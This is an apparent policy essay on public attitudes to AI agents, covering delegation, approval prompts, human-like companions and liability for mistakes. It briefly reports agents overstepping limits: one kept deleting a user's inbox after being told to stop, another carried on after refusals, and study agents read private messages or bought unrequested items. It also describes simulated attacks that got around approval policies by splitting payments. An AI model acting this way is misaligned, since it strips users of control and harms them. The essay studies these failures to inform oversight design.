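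The claim about efficiency was about companies, so the change doesn't show that participants expected agents to save them time. Part of the shift may also reflect a warmer view of AI overall. The share of participants who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but by only about one point in South Africa. People who feel better about AI may find a proactive agent less annoying even if they haven't changed their minds about anything specific it does.

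This is compatible with the result of the glasses forum, where deliberation made both Americans and Indians less favourable to glasses that decide alone when to record. A proactive agent can offer help and leave the decision to the user, so people can become more comfortable with such offers without agreeing to let the agent act on them unasked.

### Agents that ask about culture

Participants in the 2024 forum were more supportive of agents tailored to a culture or region than of standardised ones. Participants from both countries in the industry-wide forum were too, and they also preferred that the agent ask them about norms rather than guess.

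Norms matter more when an agent acts than when it only answers. If a chatbot suggests too casual a greeting for a message to the user's future father-in-law, the user can correct it. If an agent sends the message, the father-in-law sees the mistake and may blame the user. An agent might also order food that a guest's religion forbids or schedule a meeting on a holiday.

Location and language are weak guides to a user's religion or customs. An agent might assume that the owner of a phone in Mumbai set to Hindi celebrates Diwali, but the owner could be Muslim, Christian or a visitor. Even if the guess were right for 80% of people with the same location and language, the agent would be wrong about one person in five, and most of those people would be members of minorities. Better guesses would probably require collecting more personal data, which raises the privacy concerns that made participants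 want safeguards.

Asking has drawbacks too. Being asked directly about religion can feel more intrusive than having the agent guess, and few people want to fill in a questionnaire about their customs before ordering dinner. The agent could instead wait until a norm is relevant and then ask about it, for example by checking whether any of the guests avoid certain foods. It could treat the user's answer as a standing instruction for future dinners, as long as it doesn't apply one guest's diet to everybody.

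### How far the willingness reaches

People were delegating much less than these preferences might suggest. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, 53% of people aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older adults used AI tools daily, but the Collective Intelligence Project found that financial delegation was "nearly nonexistent" as of August 2025. Some people may have been unwilling to delegate, while others may have had no access to a product that could do it, and the finding does not distinguish between the two.

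The result also depends on what counts as delegation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines it as adopting an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking or thought of one's own. By that definition, someone who moves their savings wherever a chatbot suggests has delegated the decision, even though they make the transfer themselves. According to the paper, most existing studies measure people's intentions or reported use rather than their actual reliance on AI. Financial delegation in this broader sense could be more common than the sixth round's finding implies.

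One result seems to show that people are much more willing to hand over decisions. In the sixth round, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project reports 36.6% for the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries.

However, this question compares AI with a group that people rated poorly. In the sixth round, people trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second most, while elected representatives were near the bottom with civil servants and social media platforms. A person can think a chatbot would do better than their representative without wanting either to decide for them.

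The ninth round supports this reading. One question was about the best way to make decisions in the respondent's community. About half of respondents (49.7%) wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI explaining the issues. Another 8.4% preferred to have a human decide for them, and only 3.7% preferred to leave the decision to an AI. If the same people answered both questions, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could outperform their representatives did not choose to have AI decide.

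| Role for AI in civic life, ninth round | Share choosing it or comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Generate their arguments | 30.6% |
| Represent their arguments | 26.6% |
| Attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Decide on their behalf | 3.7% |

The first and last rows are alternative answers to one question, and the other three show how many people would be comfortable with each role. The fewest people accepted the roles in which the AI would take the person's place altogether.

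This reluctance goes beyond doubts about AI's competence. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. A widely endorsed reason was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, which remains true even if the technology improves.

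Sentencing and lawmaking are very different from booking a hotel, and they bind people who never agreed to use an agent. On the civic question closest to standing limits, 33.0% of respondents preferred a quick answer from an AI applying rules people had already made over attending a longer meeting in person. That is far more than the 3.7% who wanted AI to decide for them, but the two questions offered different alternatives, and part of the appeal may have been avoiding the meeting.

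## Whether approval prompts give users real control

The eight in ten people who preferred agents that ask permission presumably expected to think before answering. The disagreement between people who favour asking and people who favour standing limits is partly factual, because they differ on whether a prompt makes users consider the decision.

An approval prompt holds back a step that the AI model has proposed, such as pressing a "pay now" button, until the user responds. The software around the model describes the step to the user and carries it out only if the user allows it. If the user refuses, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Many products also let the user approve all similar steps from then on.

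For an approval prompt to give users real control, the software has to enforce the pause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. Her request for confirmation was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. Even an enforced refusal may leave the user unsure what the agent is doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software developer who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

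### Where to put the prompts

An agent that asks before every step gives the user the most chances to object but also the most interruptions. It could instead present its whole plan and ask once, but a plan written before the agent has opened any websites can't include the fees and demands it will find there. Asking only before actions that can't be undone requires someone to identify those actions correctly in advance. A spending threshold is easier to check, but it doesn't catch harms that involve no spending.

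The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent takes 40 steps to arrange the weekend in Lisbon, and the user would refuse four of them if they noticed:

- At step 10, the agent uploads a passport scan to a hotel's website.
- At step 20, it pays $300 for a nonrefundable flight on the wrong day.
- At step 30, it adds $15 of travel insurance, which the user could still cancel.
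- At step 40, it emails a colleague to say the user will be away.

Between steps 20 and 40, the agent also pays $190 for the hotel and tells it about a late arrival. The user wants both, but neither can be undone.

The user spends a minute reading the plan and ten seconds on each other prompt. The plan mentions the insurance and the email to the colleague, but the other two problems only arise later. The user has a 90% chance of noticing a problem at the first prompt, and each further prompt multiplies that chance by 0.95, so it falls to 34% at the twentieth prompt and 12% at the fortieth. The average number of harmful steps caught is the sum of the chances of noticing each one.

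| When the agent asks | Prompts | User's time | Harmful steps caught, attention falling | Harmful steps caught, attention steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 40 | 6 min 40 s | 1.2 of 4 | 3.6 of 4 |
| Once, about the whole plan | 1 | 1 min | 1.8 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 |
| Before actions that can't be undone | 5 | 50 s | 2.5 of 4 | 2.7 of 4 |
| Before payments over $100 | 2 | 20 s | 0.9 of 4 | 0.9 of 4 |

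If attention falls this quickly, users catch twice as many harmful steps with five well-placed prompts as with forty, but asking every time works best if attention stays steady. The two approaches work equally well when each prompt lowers the user's chance of noticing a harmful step by about 1.3%, so the choice depends heavily on how fast real people tire.

Asking less often also leaves gaps. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes simulated attacks on an agent whose user becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, the attack success rate was 31%, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The user's growing tendency to approve was an assumption, so the exact figures matter less than where the failures occurred. An attacker could also split a large payment into small ones, which worked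 every time unless the policy capped the total.

### What software developers do with prompts

Most evidence from real use comes from software developers, whose agents ask permission to run commands and change files. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

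These figures are self-reported, and the researchers think they probably underestimate the share of people who have become less careful. But 76.6% of respondents also said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who approves requests to read files without checking them may still check a request to delete one.

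Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful reading, because an attentive user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if those 97 were harmless. Distinguishing attention from habit requires planting a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

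That decline is very roughly 2% per prompt. In the Lisbon example, asking before every step stops being the better choice once the decline reaches 1.3%. The starting level is more worrying, since five in six testers missed the command even when they were fresh. But they were working in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they probably had less reason to be careful than someone spending their own money. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

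Failures outside the laboratory follow a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

Even users who look closely may miss an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants easily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. Many did test the work, but with generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem.

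Some experienced users appear to have changed how they supervise agents rather than stopped supervising them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruptions may work well for code, which a developer can usually restore to an earlier version, but an interruption comes too late once the agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket.

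### How ordinary users compare

Software practitioners understand the technology better than the forum participants, but they may answer hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them about cryptic commands. A traveller who books two trips a year would see far fewer prompts, and "Pay $300 for this flight?" is easier to judge than a line of code. Most Americans in the glasses forum spent no time on AI tools for work or school, whereas all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had used agents. Those respondents also volunteered through professional contacts and social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

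The participants in Yan's experiment were closer to the general public. In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and chores afterwards. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan calls these actions overreach. Participants were split into three groups. The first approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

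| Result | Asked about every action | AI model decides when to ask | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time on prompts and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who faced every action seem to have read the prompts before deciding. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Someone clicking "allow" by habit would have treated both the same way. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, because a user can welcome a phone call they never requested. Even so, 35% let the agent read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work document.

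The experiment provides little evidence that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. The group with an AI reviewer saw all seven overreach actions among ten prompts, yet blocked no more of them than the group that saw 18 prompts. A session with 18 prompts may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The results for rules set in advance complicate the case for standing limits. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both of the agent's attempts to read it without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose one. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants did not know what requests were coming.

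Yan cannot explain why this group approved more than the others. Participants saw only the actions covered by their "ask" rules, so the approval rates are hard to compare. Their four categories were also much broader than a limit like "up to $550 for this trip", so more specific rules might have worked better. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, although some were much better protected than others.

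### The case for fewer and better prompts

People who favour approval prompts can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep them. They can argue that if users approve dozens of trivial requests by habit, the agent should stop making those requests. Claude Code's figures give this argument some support, since users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users clearly do push back when they have something to decide.

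The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. People either checked the work only at the end or also checked it when the agent paused at points that a mathematical model had selected to save time. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so finding it sooner leaves less work to redo. The researchers did not compare these checks with asking before every step.

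Supervision can also protect people from manipulative websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, people overseeing a web agent were less likely to fall for designs that steer users into unwanted choices. They often avoided these designs by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, but some missed actions because they were switching between the agent's plan and the live page. The agent asked before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but people were frustrated when it chose between several acceptable options without consulting them.

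A better prompt would show the consequences of an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without context, so that the user has to guess. Describing the action may still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a colleague looks harmless to a user who doesn't know that the agent copied their bank details into it ten steps earlier.

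Records and undo buttons would make users less reliant on approval prompts. In a study of 12 people, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's work helped them find errors faster. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of the practitioners they surveyed wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but 42.1% sometimes skipped its reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. A log therefore helps most when it lists payments, deletions and messages first. Yan suggests that agents could give users a short countdown to cancel a reversible action, and let them undo it afterwards.

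Agents could then ask for approval only before actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that these made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers, but nearly half of all the actions were software work. Travel and shopping involve more payments and messages, and in the Lisbon example 5 of the 40 steps, or 12.5%, can't be undone.

### How current products ask

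OpenAI's consumer agent, ChatGPT Work, takes a similar approach. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to approve access to websites when asked and to review requests for confirmation. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent asks before using a website by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Consequential actions need separate confirmation under either setting. OpenAI's guidance for the desktop app lists sharing personal information, making purchases and deleting among the actions that require confirmation.

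OpenAI lets organisations choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval when using connected apps, which can include email. It can ask before reading or changing anything, ask only before making changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically. Whether a user sees a prompt before the agent sends a message can therefore depend on their employer's settings.

Anthropic has moved further from approval prompts. It made automatic checking the default for Claude Code on most plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky, and Claude then looks for another approach. Anthropic had earlier found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review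 every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other products have given users less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

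### Findings that would favour each side

Approval rates alone can't settle the dispute. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors, which the software blocks before they cause harm. The most useful test would follow ordinary people for months as they use agents with their own accounts.

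If those people kept catching most planted errors when prompts were few and showed the consequences, the case for asking would be much stronger. If they caught fewer over time even then, while specific limits they had set themselves stopped more unwanted actions without blocking wanted ones, the evidence would favour standing limits. The 89% that Anthropic reports isn't evidence for those limits, because its check applies the company's judgement as well as the user's instructions. A user who relies on that check may be safer than one who clicks through prompts, but has handed part of the decision to the company.

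## Agents as companions and as go-betweens in human relationships

A user's approval settles most questions about a hotel booking, but fewer when an agent comforts the user after a breakup or writes to their sister. Debates about such cases often conflate three questions: whether an agent may seem human, whether a user may form an attachment to it, and whether it may act in the user's relationships with other people. The answers can differ. One user may feel nothing for a travel-booking agent with a human name and a cheerful manner, while another grows fond of a plain program. An agent with no personality can still send a message that a friend thinks the user wrote.

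### Agents that seem human

Participants in the 2024 forum favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Stanford CDDRL adds that participants wanted users to know when an agent is picking up on such cues or responding in "human-like" ways, and to learn about AI before using it. Neither account gives percentages, so it is unclear how widely participants supported these views. Meta's own summary of the forum omits the finding and covers only personalisation and cultural tailoring.

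Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight and the traveller types an angry message in capitals. An agent that responds to emotional cues might drop the small talk and offer two replacement flights. Under the participants' condition, the traveller would also have to know that the agent was reading their mood.

The 2023 forum on chatbots has figures for each country. All the percentages in this table come from the survey after deliberation.

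| Support in 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48.2% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 43.4% |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Use the user's emotional cues, only if the user is informed | 68.0% | 76.3% | 69.2% | 61.3% |
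| Use conversational tactics to draw out deepest thoughts and feelings, only if the user is informed | 71.2% | 56.2% | 66.3% | 56.4% |

Informing the user made a difference of 33 to 43 points, far more than any difference between countries. People were divided on human-likeness itself. Deliberation raised the average rating from 4.80 to 5.57 in Spain but lowered it from 5.20 to 4.77 in Germany. In Spain, support among those who gave a rating rose from 40% to 54%, so the change doesn't come from undecided people making up their minds.

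Among Germans, 45.4% preferred chatbots that are not human-like and 39.6% preferred ones that are, but 57.9% supported making chatbots as human-like as possible if users are informed. Many were apparently willing to permit a design they would not have chosen.

They also distinguished between noticing feelings and drawing them out. A chatbot that responds to a sad message uses what the user has already revealed, but one that coaxes out their deepest thoughts may get them to reveal something they would have kept private. In Germany, support for drawing feelings out was 20 points lower than for noticing them. Chang and colleagues write that it was lower in all four countries, but their table shows it slightly higher in Brazil.

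People did not want constant reminders, however. When the 2023 forum asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, the most popular answer in every country was once, at registration, though it did not win a majority in any of them. Support for a reminder with every response fell during the event from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. No more than 5% in any country thought there was no need to tell users at all.

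An agent can also seem human without being designed to. In the Global Dialogues, 36.3% of respondents had felt at some point that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 58.3% would find spontaneous questions convincing as a sign of consciousness, 54.3% learning over time, and 36.5% statements of empathy. A proactive agent that remembers its user asks spontaneous questions and learns over time as part of its normal work. Removing its sympathetic phrases might therefore do less to change how human it seems than a designer would hope.

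### Attachment and romance

The 2023 forum asked directly about romance with chatbots. Again, the figures show support after deliberation.

| Support in 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
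| Let users interact in any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

Roughly three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots to go no further than friendship. This was one of the most popular limits in the forum, but it still allows users to become very attached to a friendly companion and depend heavily on it.

Support for the other two proposals depended heavily on their wording. In Brazil, 63.7% would let users interact with chatbots however they wished within the law, but only 37.7% agreed when the proposal mentioned romance, even though that version also required users to be informed. At least four in ten Brazilians must have supported both limiting chatbots to friendship and letting users do anything legal. These people may not have had romance in mind when they rated the broader proposal, or they may have wanted friendship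 to be the default limit, which users could change.

As they deliberated, Germans became more supportive of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Among those who gave a rating, support rose from 30% to 39% and the average rating rose by a statistically significant 0.53 points, but more than half still opposed it.

Press coverage later attributed these results to the wrong forum. In April 2025, Social Media Today reported that the Stanford lab had "recently" surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Those people had deliberated in October 2023, and Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) had announced the results a year before the article. The mistake was easy to make because Stanford had just released its report on the 2024 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community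 Forum on Generative AI*, a web page about the 2024 forum, also lists the article as media coverage of that forum's results. The romance figures come from the 2023 forum, so they are not evidence of opinion in the five countries of the 2024 forum.

The two forums also produced different results on loneliness. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose after deliberation from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany, from 43.6% to 54.2% in Spain and from 39.9% to 45.6% in the United States, but stayed at about 48% in Brazil. In 2024, Stanford CDDRL found that approval of a similar statement about AI fell.

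The 2024 participants became more positive about AI overall, so a general loss of enthusiasm for AI can't explain the fall. The difference may come from the countries or from the subject, since an agent that books flights is less obviously a companion than a chatbot that holds long conversations. Participants favoured agents that respond to emotion, but they also grew more doubtful that AI relieves loneliness. They may have wanted warmth because it makes an agent more pleasant to deal with, rather than because they wanted a companion.

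In the 2025 Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project also found that 54% of respondents considered AI companions acceptable for lonely people and 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable. The finding that 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI has attracted attention, but Agnew notes that respondents were asked to suppose AI had become advanced enough.

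The 17% who found romance with AI acceptable are far fewer than the roughly 37% in the 2023 forum who would let informed users pursue it. The samples and questions both differ, and a person can disapprove of a relationship without wanting a company to prevent it. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults about agents that, for example, notice when someone is overwhelmed and suggest a break. Similarly, respondents were much more likely to be glad that such agents existed for others than to seek them out themselves, though some may have had no need for one.

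People's views of attachment to AI depended on who was becoming attached. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, only 12.6% said that the risks of AI companionship for a lonely older person generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends entirely on the individual. For children, 87.4% feared emotional dependency and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment, although 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool. Yet parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (54.5% versus 42.2%).

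### Warmth and its risks

People who favour warm agents can point out that many users already want them. In the Global Dialogues, 43% of respondents used AI for emotional support at least weekly, and 15% did so daily. These figures probably overstate use in the general population, since the respondents were people who sign up for online research, but the habit still seems common. An agent that answers a distressed user impersonally may leave them feeling worse. Somebody who is housebound and has outlived their friends may realistically have no one else to talk to, and refusing them a friendly agent for their own good is hard to justify if they know it is an AI.

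Warmth could also make an agent better at errands. A user who feels at ease may admit that they can't afford the hotel their friends have chosen, and the agent can then look for a cheaper one nearby.

The case for limits begins with the company's control over the agent. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argues that companies explicitly design AI companions to deepen engagement, using memory, customised personas and replies that mirror the user's feelings. Unlike a company, a friend who wants longer conversations does not usually make money from them. The company can also change or withdraw the companion at any time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, one user wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight".

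Attachment may also draw people away from each other. The Khazanah Research Institute cites a study of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who had chatted with AI as a romantic partner preferred communicating with it over a real person. People who find others difficult may be more likely to seek out an AI partner, so this doesn't establish that the AI caused the preference.

Attachment to an AI agent carries more risk because the agent can spend money and send messages. A lonely user who sees an agent as a friend might be reluctant to refuse its suggestions, or might stop checking them. The attachment would then weaken the approval prompts and spending limits meant to keep the user in control. Experiments can partly test whether this happens.

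### Experiments with human-like design

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like system. Participants who explained their impressions mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a question suggested the idea.

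In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two presentations with two conversational styles. The chatbot had either a robot icon and quick, uniform replies, or a human icon, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven response times. Its conversation was either factual or warm, and the warm versions expressed empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

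The version with both human-like features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither. People also sent it more messages, though the effect was small (a quarter of a standard deviation) and may be partly due to the chatbot itself writing more.

Making the chatbot more human-like did not measurably increase participants' trust in it. In a game with real rewards, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small average effect. Participants also rated the human-like version no more competent or intelligent, which may explain why they didn't trust it with more points.

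The effects behind these averages varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like presentation but a factual manner made people less inclined to do any of these. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat the country results as exploratory. Even so, given these differences, it is risky to assume that one personality would suit everyone or that one rule against human-like design would protect everyone equally.

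The results weaken the claim that human-like design automatically makes people trust AI too much. They are much less informative about dependence, which may take months to develop. A four-minute chat about cooking can't show what happens when a grieving person talks to the same agent every night. The researchers acknowledge that effects could differ in a crisis, with financial or medical advice, or with voice instead of text. All of them worked at Google, which sells AI products, when they did the research.

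The experiments are also relevant to the condition that forum participants attached to human-like design. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI, and most people in the first experiment found it human-like anyway. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people's relationships with ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, describes users who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Informing users prevents deception, which participants most clearly objected to, but people can know that an agent is an AI and still come to depend on it. The limit to friendly companionship does more to address attachment, but only romantic attachment.

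### Messages to other people

When an agent helps a user with a real-life relationship, it involves another person who never chose to use it. Participants in the 2024 forum found this help more permissible when the other person was informed. Participants in the 2023 forum reached a similar conclusion about chatbots. Both results come from after deliberation. Chang and colleagues present these proposals under the heading of romance, but the wording covers "relationships with other humans" generally.

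| Support in 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow AI help without the other person knowing | 29.0% | 18.3% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Allow AI help only if the other person knows | 57.3% | 61.6% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| On a scale between the two: nearer "even if the other person does not know" | 18.6% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 19.9% |
| On a scale between the two: nearer "only if the other person knows" | 64.5% | 69.9% | 71.1% | 63.1% |

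The last two rows come from a question that asked people to place themselves on a scale between the two positions, with the middle and "don't know" also available. Roughly one in five people opposed allowing help only if the other person knows. They might have objected to AI help altogether, or to the duty to disclose it. Few people chose secrecy on the scale, so the first explanation probably accounts for many of them.

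Suppose Maya forgets a close friend's birthday and asks her agent to help her apologise. The agent could suggest a few sentences for Maya to rewrite and send, or it could write the whole message and send it once she approves. It could also answer the friend's reply while Maya is at work.

An apology matters to the friend partly because it seems to show that Maya thought about what she had done. If the agent chose the words, the friend is judging Maya by a message she may have only glanced at. The friend may then write back about how lonely the birthday was, believing that only Maya will read it. Maya's approval doesn't resolve either problem, because she can't consent on the friend's behalf. If the friend knows about the agent, they can give less weight to the wording, save private details for a phone call or ask Maya to write the messages herself.

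Disclosure also has drawbacks. An apology labeled as AI-written may hurt more than a clumsy one the sender wrote. People have long asked friends to look over difficult letters without telling the recipient. A user with dyslexia might have to reveal the condition to explain why they needed help. The forum proposals did not distinguish between correcting someone's spelling and inventing an apology for them, and a rule that treats the two alike would be hard to defend.

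The argument for disclosure is strongest when the agent carries on the conversation by itself, because the friend is dealing with an agent without having agreed to. Meta reports that participants in the industry-wide forum consistently prioritised being informed when they interact with an AI agent, and the friend has the same interest in knowing. The agent could pass on a message for Maya by writing "Maya's assistant here, she'll call you tonight". If it writes "I feel terrible about this" under her name, it is acting as her, and the friend won't learn that from an approval prompt on Maya's phone.

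## Who should answer when an agent makes a mistake

When an agent buys the wrong ticket or sends a message its user never wanted, the user may want a person to step in, a way to undo the action, compensation for the loss, and somebody to hold responsible. Meeting one of these demands doesn't meet the others. A helpful person on the phone may have no power to reverse a payment. An insurer can repay a traveller without deciding who was at fault, and a court can find a company at fault when the company has no money left to compensate the user.

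The sixth Global Dialogues round touched on all four demands and how strictly the law should treat AI. The Collective Intelligence Project reports exact figures for some answers and describes others only roughly.

| Subject | Answers in the sixth round | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| A person to step in when AI makes an error | 94% wanted this | People who use AI daily for work |
| Mistakes that are easy to undo | People wanted this (no percentage) | Participants in general |
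| Automatic refunds for financial mistakes that AI causes | Three-quarters called them very important | Either daily work users or all participants |
| Primary accountability | "Most" chose builders over users or regulators | Participants in general |
| Stricter rules than for ordinary apps | Nearly half wanted them | All participants |

### Human backup and refunds

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the expectation of human backup "nearly universal", but the 94% figure covers only people who use AI every day for work. Daily users of any kind made up about half of the sample, so that 94% amounts to at most about half of all participants. The others may well agree, and people who rarely use AI could be even keener to have a person available, but the published figure doesn't include them.

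It is also unclear who the person would be. Someone who uses AI at work may picture a colleague correcting a faulty report. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong flight would instead need someone at the company that built the agent or at the airline.

Providing that person would probably cost much less than refunding mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a million bookings a month and gets one in fifty wrong. If each of the 20,000 mistakes takes a $30-an-hour employee 15 minutes to handle, the company spends $150,000, or 15 cents per booking. If it also refunds a $300 ticket each time, it spends another $6 million, or $6 per booking. These numbers are invented, but a company could probably afford human help easily and still have a strong reason to avoid paying refunds.

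Participants' support for refunds is therefore the more demanding result, though the published finding includes no price. In the question about permission, people had to accept slower performance in return. Some people who call refunds very important might change their minds if they had to pay, say, $6 more per booking to fund them, while others might gladly pay it, as they would for insurance.

Refunds would also give the builder a reason to improve the agent. In the example, halving the error rate would save the builder $3 per booking. If users bore the losses, the builder would gain from the same improvement only to the extent that customers noticed it.

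When a refund is automatic, the company can't wear the customer down with claim forms and delays. This may matter to people who have little trust in the company. Across the 2025 Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. So someone can like using an agent and still not want its maker to decide whether they deserve a refund.

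Support for stricter rules was weaker than support for refunds. Some people may have thought that the rules for ordinary apps were strict enough, or that companies should offer refunds without a new law. Others may have been unsure.

### The wrong flight

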